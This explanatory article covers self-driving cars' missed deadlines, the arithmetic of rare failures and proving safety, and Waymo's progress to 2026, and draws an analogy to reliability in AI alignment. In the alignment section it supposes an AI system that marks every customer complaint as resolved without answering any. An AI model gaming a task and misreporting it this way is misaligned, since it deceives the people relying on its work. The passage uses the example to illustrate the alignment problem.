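# Self-driving cars' missed deadlines and what they imply about the work of AI alignment

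## Self-driving cars, rare cases and AI alignment

A self-driving car is a car in which software and sensors do some or all of a human driver's work. Engineers have built experimental ones for decades, and early results often looked good. In 1995 a partly automated vehicle travelled more than 2,000 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and its sponsor, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, counted over 98% of the miles as hands-free. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race over 142 miles of wilderness. None of the 15 teams finished, and the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles. A year later five of 23 finalists finished, and in 2007 six vehicles completed an urban course with traffic and intersections. Google began its own project in 2009. (All these milestones appear in a timeline that Quartz compiled in 2019.)

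Companies then began to predict when cars would drive themselves, often naming dates between 2017 and 2021. They mostly missed those dates, and by 2019, according to Quartz, few would still give a specific one. Driverless taxis do now run in many US cities.

A common explanation for the delay is that software learned ordinary driving quickly, but a very large number of rare situations took most of the remaining work. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Like driving, it may require near-total reliability. If this explanation is right, early successes in alignment may be a poor guide to how much work remains, as good test drives were for self-driving cars.

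### What counts as a car that drives itself

Whether a company met its deadline often depends on what it had promised, and the word "self-driving" doesn't make that clear. People use it for a car with no driver present, a car whose occupant is not driving, and a car in which a system does any part of the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) therefore advises against the word and instead sorts systems into six levels by how the driving is divided between the system and a person.

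| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Within limits |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when alerted | Within limits |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within limits |
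| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a competent human could drive |

A Level 2 system can steer, accelerate and brake, perhaps for hours at a stretch. The person at the wheel is still the driver, because someone has to handle the events that the system cannot recognise or respond to. This is true however rare those events are, and even if the driver has stopped paying attention.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch for the system's mistakes. The system does all of the driving, and when it cannot go on, it brings the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop such as on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. A person in the car is a passenger and may sleep. At Level 3, by contrast, the person may look away from the road but has to take over within seconds of an alert. A Level 4 system can drive this way only within limits, which can be very tight.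 Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so the level alone shows little about how hard a problem the engineers have solved.

A Level 5 car must cope with any road and any weather that a typically skilled human could reasonably handle, though it may pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm. In 2017 Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, said that all carmakers were aiming for Level 5 and that none was close, a remark that Quartz included in its timeline. A company that promises a car for every road and then delivers a taxi for part of one city has achieved something real but has not kept its promise. Much of the argument about who was right in the 2010s depends on whether a writer stresses the achievement or the broken promise.

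Another weakness of the levels as a yardstick is that the manufacturer assigns them. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, since the level describes what the maker designed the system to do. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while an employee sits at the wheel and intervenes. Driverless operation is a better test of whether a deadline was met, because outsiders have a better chance of checking it. It means driving on public roads with nobody in the vehicle whose job is to take over, though passengers may be aboard.

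### Limits, safety drivers and remote help

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times in which its maker designed it to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Makers set these limits based partly on what the technology can do and partly on where they can earn money, so a small domain does not by itself prove that the technology is weak.

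Governments can also restrict where self-driving cars operate. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such a ban doesn't change what the cars were built to do, but passengers lose freeway trips just as they would if the cars couldn't drive on freeways.

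Before removing the driver, a company tests its cars with a safety driver, a person who sits in the vehicle and takes over when the automation fails. Draft rules from the California DMV (2026) put this person in the driver's seat. The rules the state later adopted require companies to test with safety drivers first, then without drivers, and only then apply to run a commercial service, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

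A disengagement is an event in which the system or the safety driver switches off a test vehicle's automated driving. For years California required companies to report their disengagements annually, along with the miles each car had driven. The number of miles per disengagement is an unreliable measure of progress, because the reporting rule could be read in two ways. The old rule, the California DMV's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. When the department dropped the requirement in 2026, it described the same rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and argued in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports had given no meaningful insight into safety. Companies could have differed over the rule too, so a low count may reflect a narrow definition of disengagement as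 easily as a good car. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over after a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably.

When a car with no safety driver cannot resolve a situation, a person elsewhere can send it advice or instructions, which is called remote assistance. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving. A person who steers and brakes over a radio link is a remote driver, and a car that depends on one has not automated that stretch of road.

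### Edge cases and the long tail

On 1 August 2019 a small single-propeller plane landed on a busy road in Parkland, Washington, south of Tacoma. *Small plane lands on Washington state road, shocking drivers* reports that a fault in the fuel system had stalled the plane and that the pilot found a break in the traffic. A nearby state trooper turned on his lights to clear the road. Dashcam footage described in Willamette Week's *Dashcam Video Shows Airplane Make Emergency Landing on Tacoma Highway This Morning* (2019) shows the plane rolling to a stop at a red light and the trooper helping to drag it to a parking lot. Nobody was hurt. One motorist, who thought he could have reached out and touched the plane, pulled over to check on the pilot.

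Driving lessons do not prepare motorists for a plane making a forced landing among them, but the drivers in Parkland knew roughly what planes are, that this one was in trouble and that they should keep clear. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and it can fail badly on something unlike any of them. The Economist used the Parkland landing to make this point a few weeks later, in an article that ran in the Star Tribune as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). It noted that most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars had by then practised for over 10 million miles and still fell short.

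Engineers call such a situation an edge case, meaning one so rare that a system has seldom or never encountered it in training or testing. An edge case may look ordinary to a person, and most are far more mundane than a plane in the road. A car can still handle some edge cases. Software that brakes for any large object ahead might have worked well in Parkland even if it couldn't recognize a plane.

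Edge cases disrupt a company's schedule mainly because there are so many of them. A long tail is a large number of individually rare situations that together account for a substantial share of failures. Suppose a car cannot handle a thousand kinds of situation, and each occurs on one trip in 100,000. Together they occur on about one trip in a hundred. An engineer who spends a month fixing one of them removes a thousandth of the problem, which barely changes the test results.

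Statisticians have a related term, the heavy-tailed distribution, in which probability falls off slowly for rare or extreme items, as in a power law, so that together they still matter. When probability falls off fast, a team that has dealt with the hundred most common situations has nearly finished. With a heavy tail, those hundred may cover most of the driving but still leave a great deal of work, and the amount left depends on how heavy the tail is.

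### One trip in a hundred

Take a car that completes 99 trips in 100 on its own. On the remaining trip a person has to grab the wheel to prevent a crash. Nobody knows beforehand which trip that will be, so somebody has to sit at the wheel for all hundred, awake and watching. The taxi company still pays a driver, and the commuter still cannot read or sleep. Cruise control and automatic emergency braking are worth having, but the greater part of the value of automated driving comes from removing the driver, and this car has delivered almost none of it. Raising its score from 90 to 99 was a large technical gain which left the same person in the same seat. (It may even have made that person worse at the job. SAE International mentions over-reliance through complacency as a reason to monitor drivers.)

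Engineers count this kind of reliability in nines. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and a failure rate of *p* is −log₁₀ *p* nines. The figure means little without its unit. The 1995 vehicle steered itself for 98% of the miles, which leaves about a mile of steering by hand on a fifty-mile drive.

A company can work around the problem without adding more nines of reliability. If the car can detect that it is in difficulty and stop safely, one person in an office can look after many vehicles. This is called remote assistance, and it works only where the rescue can wait. If the company can predict which trips will be hard, it can refuse them by limiting the service to an operational design domain. A Level 4 taxi service can use both methods. A car that needs rescue on one trip in a hundred still needs a driver if the rescue has to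 come within a second, but if it can stop and wait, it needs only a good connection and passengers who are willing to wait. Stopping can cause other problems, though. Land Line reported that California's lawmakers asked for new rules after driverless cars had, among other things, blocked emergency responders.

These problems reflect the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance, which is how badly it does on the inputs that suit it least. The 99-in-100 car is excellent on average. That would be enough for many products, such as a service that recommends films, where being wrong one time in a hundred does little harm. But a mistake on the road can kill someone, so the rare trips matter far more than their number suggests. No driver, human or automated, meets a literal worst-case standard. A driverless service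 has to show instead that harmful failures are extremely rare across all the situations its cars will encounter, including odd ones, and a good average over ordinary trips is weak evidence of that.

### The question for alignment

Suppose a company asks an AI system to clear a backlog of customer complaints, and the system marks them all as resolved without answering any. It has followed the literal instruction without doing what anyone wanted. A car that does not recognise an aircraft lacks an ability, whereas a misaligned system may be very capable but use its abilities in the wrong way. Developers can test for this on ordinary requests and correct what they find, and in doing so they learn how the system behaves in the average case.

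Average performance may be all that matters for a system that only drafts letters, but a system that handles money or runs other software with little supervision must avoid even rare failures, because a single bad action among a great many good ones could do irreversible harm. If alignment also needs near-total reliability, it is an open question whether most of its work will lie in rare cases that early success does not reveal.

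A yes rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false. AI systems might not need so many nines of reliability if people can confine them to safe tasks or catch their mistakes in time, as a safety driver does. Alignment failures might come from a few general causes, in which case one good fix would remove thousands of them at once and the thousand-situation arithmetic would not apply. The long tail might also be the wrong explanation for the delays in self-driving cars. The Economist's article in the Star Tribune attributed them partly to the technology industry's habit of making grand promises. If the announced dates were never serious forecasts, missing them is weak evidence of how difficult the work is. A long tail also need not surprise people who measure it early. The missed dates suggest that the companies either had not measured it or had done so and announced the dates anyway.

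## The arithmetic of rare failures

A company that wants to take the driver out of its cars has to find the situations they handle badly, fix them, and prove that the remaining failures are rare enough. The work each task takes grows at a different rate as the car gets better. Engineers could fix the last fault in a car tomorrow and still need years of driving to prove it. They could also know precisely how often a car fails without knowing what it will fail at next.

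### Proving that failures are rare

The best-known calculation of the cost of proof comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Suppose a car has a chance *F* of a failure in any one mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it gets through a mile cleanly is 1 − *F*, and the chance that it gets through *n* miles cleanly is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Testers who have watched a car drive *n* clean miles can work out how likely a car with failure rate *F* would have been to produce that record. Once the likelihood is down to 5%, they can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*. They therefore need

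(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *F* is tiny the logarithm of 1 − *F* is almost exactly −*F*. So *n* is about 3/*F*. To show that something happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive about three million miles without it happening.

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If *F* is that rate, the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would take 12.5 years. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Even the 10 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by 2019 are only about 4% of the 275 million needed.

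The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer harder questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
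|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take the hundred cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% better, showing it would take 215 billion miles, a figure that Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Safety also gets harder to prove as cars improve, because better cars have fewer of the events that testers need to count.

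The columns for injuries and crashes show more achievable mileages. A company with a few hundred cars can drive 65 million miles in a few years, so it will know a good deal about its crash rate long before it knows its death rate. Until then, it has to estimate its death rate from its crash rate. That is reasonable if automated cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers, but a car that never scrapes a bumper might still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian.

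Kalra and Paddock were asking about proving safety before release. After release, the miles add up quickly. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a fleet that did 1% of that driving would pass 275 million miles in under four days. But the public would be sharing the road with cars whose death rate nobody had yet established, so Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. People still disagree about how to treat this period. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) contrasted two views. A neurosurgeon compared driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early, while a writer thought that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. Schneier cited the RAND calculation as a reason to look for other measures.

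The formula assumes that the car stays the same from the first mile to the last, but companies keep changing their software. After each update, a company has to either start counting again or argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Engineers had seen this problem well before self-driving cars. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, complained that Kalra and Paddock mention neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, aerospace predecessors who wrote almost a quarter of a century earlier.

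### Finding failures and fixing them

The effort needed to prove a system safe depends only on its total failure rate, but the effort needed to find and fix its failures depends on how that total is divided among different kinds of failure. Two simple models show how much difference this division makes.

In the first model the frequencies follow a power law. Rank the kinds of failure from the most common to the least, and let the *k*-th have a probability proportional to 1/*k*². The second kind is then a quarter as common as the top one, and the tenth is a hundredth as common. Suppose engineers fix the *k* most common kinds. The failure rate that remains is proportional to

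1/(*k*+1)² + 1/(*k*+2)² + 1/(*k*+3)² + …

which for large *k* is very close to 1/*k*. To cut the failure rate tenfold, and so gain a nine, they need ten times as many fixes in total. They also have to find those kinds of failure before they can fix them. The *k*-th kind turns up once in a number of miles proportional to *k*², so reaching ten times as far down the list takes about a hundred times as many miles.

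Suppose instead that each kind of failure is half as common as the one before it. After *k* fixes, the remaining failure rate is 1/2ᵏ of what it was. A tenfold cut takes log₂ 10 fixes, or about 3.3, and the next tenfold cut takes another 3.3.

The table applies both models to a car that initially fails once every 100 miles. "Rarest fault" means the least common fault that engineers have to fix to reach that row.

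| Miles per failure | Power law: total fixes | Power law: rarest fault occurs once in | Halving: total fixes | Halving: rarest fault occurs once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 5,900 miles | 4 | 1,600 miles |
| 10,000 | 61 | 610,000 miles | 7 | 13,000 miles |
| 100,000 | 608 | 61 million miles | 10 | 100,000 miles |
| 1 million | 6,079 | 6.1 billion miles | 14 | 1.6 million miles |

Both cars would look much the same for the first few months. Six fixes or four bring them to a failure every thousand miles, and a manager who drew a line through the early results would predict quick success for both. By the last row one team has fixed 14 faults and the other more than 6,000, some of which occur about once in 6 billion miles. (These are averages. A team that wants a 95% chance of meeting a particular fault at least once has to drive about three times as far, by the same 3/*F* rule as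 before.)

The exponent also matters a great deal. If the probabilities fall as 1/*k*³, each nine takes only about 3.2 times as many fixes and 32 times as many miles. If they fall as 1/*k*^1.5, each nine takes 100 times as many fixes and 1,000 times as many miles. Knowing only that driving has a long tail is therefore not enough to support a schedule.

There is some evidence that power laws suit driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fitted a modified power law with one or two parameters to large sets of recorded trajectories from human-driven and self-driving cars. The curve matched both common behaviour and rare, dangerous deviations, with an average R² of about 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit), and did much better than models built on the bell curve. This result describes how vehicles move, but it doesn't show how many different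 faults a company's software has or how common each one is.

Both models also assume that every fix works and removes exactly one kind of failure, but real fixes can do worse. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining a system on a situation it got wrong may not cure the fault. He cites a Wired report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is training one network to do the whole job from sensors to steering, which makes it hard for engineers to tell which data would change a bad behavior. Mobileye, which sells driving systems, derives a limit on learning in a simplified model with heavy-tailed situations in *why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, and conjectures that deep networks would do worse still.

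A fix can also prevent more failures than it does in the models. Software that brakes for any large object handles fallen trees, mattresses and light aircraft. The number of fixes needed may therefore depend on how many separate abilities the car lacks, which could be far smaller than the number of odd situations on the road.

### Koopman's ceiling

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made the argument about heavy tails with a different example. His slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), start with a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. He recommended testing for three to ten times that distance. The upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

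Suppose the car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. In Koopman's favourable case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Over a billion miles the company sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes all of them. In the unfavourable case there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The overall rate is still one surprise per million miles, so at first the car performs just as it would in the favourable case. But a billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of the kinds. The company fixes roughly a thousand faults, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

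This is harsher than the power law, because all the surprises are equally rare and there are no common ones to fix first. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that with a heavy tail, a company that only drives, waits for failures and fixes them might never reach acceptable safety. Wentworth, in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, goes further and says that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails, though he grants that a fire insurer can avoid the problem by leaving the longest part of the tail to the government. His claim is too strong under the 1/*k*² law, where every fix still helps but the company runs out of money or patience before reaching acceptable safety. How close driving is to Koopman's unfavourable case is an empirical question, and his own slide on the subject is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

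Koopman's later essay explains why the number of kinds might be so large. A situation can be new to a car even if every object in it is familiar. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. A person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably directing traffic at roadworks, and the car should stay put until the sign turns round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent set of training data. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so a company can't cover every kind of situation by collecting examples of each object.

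He thinks companies need to fix only enough edge cases that the public will accept the risk from the rest, and he considers this "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. In the meantime, remote assistants can help even in situations nobody anticipated. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in just these situations. If a car detects nine in ten of the unanticipated situations it meets and gets adequate help in time, its failures in them fall tenfold, a gain of one nine. Under the power law, achieving the same gain by fixing edge cases would have required ten times as many fixes.

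### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument rests on how many kinds of failure there are. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng think engineers should worry about rarity itself. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they complain that people talk about the long tail without defining it, and argue that the shape of the distribution "is not essential". They think driving is hard because of the curse of rarity, by which they mean that dangerous events are so rare, in surroundings with so many variables, that most of the data contains almost nothing about them.

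They support the claim with a theorem about how neural networks learn. Training software adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. For each step, it averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction of change that would most improve the network's performance. Suppose that only a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the examples are dangerous events, and that the uneventful ones add noise to the estimate but contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the software set the uneventful examples' contributions to zero. Averaging over more examples reduces variance in proportion, so if one example in a million is dangerous, the software needs at least a million times as many examples to learn equally well.

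The theorem also assumes that a typical example from uneventful driving contributes as much as one from a dangerous moment. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. It is probably less true later, because a network that already handles ordinary driving has little to correct there and so produces less noise. The tenfold penalty for each power of ten may therefore overstate the problem for a mature system.

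The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train only on the dangerous events. Liu and Feng report that a similar method of theirs greatly reduced the variance when they used it to test cars' safety. But it is hard to decide which events to keep. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they noted that crashes alone are not enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. A safer car has fewer crashes and near misses, so its developers have less to learn from when they need the most precision.

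The two simple models help show how far Liu and Feng are right about the shape of the distribution. Under both, the miles needed to find the next fault rise about tenfold with every nine. Rarity alone causes that rise, as it does for the miles needed for proof. The shape does affect the number of faults to fix, which rises by 3.3 per nine if each kind of failure is half as common as the last, but is multiplied by ten under the power law. A company with a few rare faults can reproduce them in simulation or on a test track once it knows about them, and be done. If it has a hundred thousand, most of its difficulty comes from the shape of the distribution.

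### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why the technology had taken so long. Karpathy recalled a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in one of the Google project's cars, that went perfectly. He thought then that the technology was very close. He describes what followed as a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. He estimated that the team got through two or three more in his roughly five years at Tesla, though he wasn't sure of the number.

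One perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. A car that fails on one ride in ten will give a passenger a perfect ride 90% of the time. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, it takes about 30 perfect rides in a row to show with 95% confidence that a car fails on fewer than one ride in ten, and about 3,000 to show that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand.

Suppose that a car needs seven nines before its maker can remove the driver. A good demonstration may already show the first, but the other six, or 86% of the work, are still to come. At Tesla's pace as Karpathy remembers it, each nine took about 1.7 to 2.5 years, so six more would take 10 to 15. A sensible person in that car in 2014 could have expected a product in three or four years by assuming that a car which could do 90% of the job was 90% finished.

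Seven is an illustrative figure, and Karpathy did not give a unit for his nines. Per mile, the RAND report's rates for human drivers come to about 5.7 nines for avoiding reported crashes, 6.1 for avoiding injuries and 8 for avoiding deaths, so seven falls between the last two.

Equal work per nine is a fairly hopeful assumption. It matches the halving model, in which every nine takes another 3.3 fixes, provided that each fix takes the same work and faults are easy to find. Under the power law, a team that wants seven nines needs about 6 million fixes, of which the first nine accounts for six. Nobody fixes 6 million faults by hand, so if driving were like that, a company would have to find methods that remove many faults at once or keep its cars away from most of the tail. Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained several nines in five years. If he is right, this suggests that progress was much faster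 than fixing faults one by one under a 1/*k*² law would allow. But his figure is a rough memory of one programme, and Tesla's fleet, computing power and methods were all growing at the time. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last and a company's resources also grow tenfold, the nines will arrive at a steady pace and seem to take equal work.

Patel raised a different doubt, suggesting that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense. Newer AI models now come with these, so the later nines might take less work than the early ones did. Karpathy was not fully persuaded. He said that the newer models are still quite fallible and that nobody yet knows how much of that work they save.

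### How reliable human drivers are

Three years before Karpathy's interview, Vance (2022) had also suggested, in *Humans are very reliable agents*, that each nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort, and had tried to estimate how many nines a human driver has. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. Vance writes this as 99.999999999%, which has eleven nines, but one in 10¹⁰ is ten nines, or 99.99999999%. Even with the correction, the estimated failure rate for drivers is about five powers of ten lower than that of the most reliable AI text generator Vance mentions, which reached about 99.997% reliability.

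Vance presents the numbers as rough, and several readers disputed what they mean. One pointed out that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so an alert driver does much better than average. (Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol.) Another replied that the average is the right comparison if automated cars replace every driver. Others gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles to forgive mistakes.

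The most damaging objection is that drivers make many small decisions per mile, not 100 life-or-death ones, and can usually correct a wrong decision with the next. As an invented example, suppose a driver gets one decision in a hundred wrong, which at 100 decisions per mile means one mistake per mile. Suppose also that each mistake leaves four chances to recover, such as noticing the drift, braking, swerving, or being noticed by the other driver, and that each chance fails one time in a hundred. A mistake then ends in a death one time in 100 million. At one mistake per mile, that is one death per 100 million miles, which is the actual American rate, even though the driver's individual decisions are only 99% reliable (two nines).

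The target is still about eight nines per mile, but no single component has to be right 9,999,999,999 times in 10 billion. Engineers can combine much less reliable parts, provided that the parts fail independently. That condition is most likely to break down in edge cases. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A driver who overlooks a pedestrian may see her on a second glance, but such a system may miss her yellow raincoat in frame after frame. If the four chances to recover always fail together, they help no more than one would, and the driver in the example kills someone every hundred miles.

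## Waymo, 2009 to 2026

About a dozen engineers, several of them from teams in DARPA's races, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. One of the engineers, Dmitri Dolgov, is now co-chief executive of Waymo and told the story to an investor in George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World’s Most Trusted Driver*. By 2012 the project had a dozen cars, and Google said they had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident.

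On 25 September 2012, California's governor rode to Google's headquarters in one of the company's self-driving cars to sign a law on the technology. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the audience they could "count on one hand" the years until people would get to experience it. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported the remark that day, though some later accounts date it to 2014. Brin also said that the software made a person take over in construction zones, and that the fleet had gone only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, which he called "not good enough".

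It was far from good enough. By the 3/*F* rule, 50,000 miles without an intervention of this kind show with 95% confidence only that such interventions happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash roughly once in 530,000 miles. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because not every intervention prevents a crash. Still, Brin named a date even though he clearly had a measurement that warranted caution.

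Sergey Brin gave two forecasts at the signing of California's driverless car bill in September 2012. One was for five years, or September 2017. *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported the other, that he expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade, or by September 2022. Waymo, which Google had turned into a separate company in 2016, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, three years after the first date and nearly two years before the second.

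### Promises and milestones

Chris Urmson, who then led the project, made a more personal promise in a TED talk in March 2015. His elder son was 11 and would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and Urmson said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. The boy reached that age around autumn 2019, when Waymo was carrying paying passengers in some suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel.

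| Promise | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to experience self-driving cars (Brin) | September 2012 | September 2017 | Waymo took selected Phoenix residents on rides with safety drivers from April 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
| Self-driving cars will be commercially available (Brin) | September 2012 | September 2022 | Met in October 2020, as a taxi service in part of the Phoenix area |
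| Urmson's son will not need a licence | March 2015 | Autumn 2019 | Missed |
| Waymo will open a ride service to the public | Early 2018 | End of 2018 | Met in December 2018, but with safety drivers |

None of these promises mentioned a place, and when Waymo kept one, it did so in only one metropolitan area. Waymo also did not put a self-driving car on sale.

Waymo grew slowly at first. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives its driverless mileage in Phoenix as 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. The company added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It reached 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026. The weekly count grew fivefold from May 2023 to May 2024 and fivefold again by April 2025, but only doubled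 by March 2026.

The best recent count comes from California, where companies must report their rides to the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides for September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, though only 8% above the weekly peak in April.

Waymo had also set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. eWeek had extrapolated the early growth and expected a million by early that year. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) estimates four million rides a month, which would put the company close to its target, but the estimate starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That figure is probably too high, because California as a whole had only about 1.5 million in its record month. A bit over half of the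 cars in Herger's list are in California. If the rest are equally busy, the national total in September was around 650,000 rides a week, and Waymo would have to increase it by roughly half in three months to meet its target.

Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities (InsideEVs, *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, 2026). It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). The fleet was still at 4,000 in November, so Waymo may miss that interim target too.

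### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo began by shrinking the problem. It chose a part of the Phoenix area with wide, dry, well-marked streets, and through 2024 its driverless cars stayed off freeways altogether. Even now the service areas that Herger lists come to about 1,600 square miles, roughly the size of Rhode Island. The five areas in Waymo's safety statistics have no appreciable snow. (Denver, which Waymo opened to the public in September 2026, does.)

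Within those areas, the cars use detailed maps that the company makes by driving the streets beforehand. The maps show the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car can concentrate on detecting whatever moves or has changed. They help least in construction zones, where Brin's car had handed control back to him in 2012.

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Dolgov says his university team's car had the same three kinds of sensor in 2007, though every component has changed since. A laser pulse bounces off a pedestrian whatever the colour of her clothes, so the lidar may detect someone the cameras miss. The car's software still has to interpret the echo correctly, so the sensors are only partly independent.

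Waymo relied on simulation for much of the testing and training that road miles could not provide. By August 2024 it had driven about 15 million miles with no driver and tens of billions in simulation, more than a thousand simulated miles for each driverless one. According to Dolgov, engineers run each new version of the software in simulation before it goes on the road, which partly offsets the problem that every update restarts the count of miles driven on the current version. He says they also turn one odd event from the road into thousands of variations, so that an event too rare to learn from becomes common in training. They invent situations that no Waymo has encountered as well.

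Simulation's weakness is realism, since a good score proves little if simulated pedestrians don't walk like real ones. Engineers also have to know how often each invented scene would occur in the real world. An engineer can generate a wildly improbable scene, Dolgov said, "but then what do you do with that?" Simulation can produce more of the surprises Waymo has already seen or thought of, but it helps less with those nobody has thought of yet, as in Koopman's unfavourable case.

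The project's AI methods changed several times. Early on it used decision trees and hand-designed visual features. Around 2012 convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from examples, made the cars much better at recognising objects. From 2017 transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, helped predict what other road users would do, since a sequence of movements is somewhat like a sentence. More recently Waymo has added models trained on both images and text, for their general knowledge of the world. It trains very large models and then distils them into smaller ones that can run in the car.

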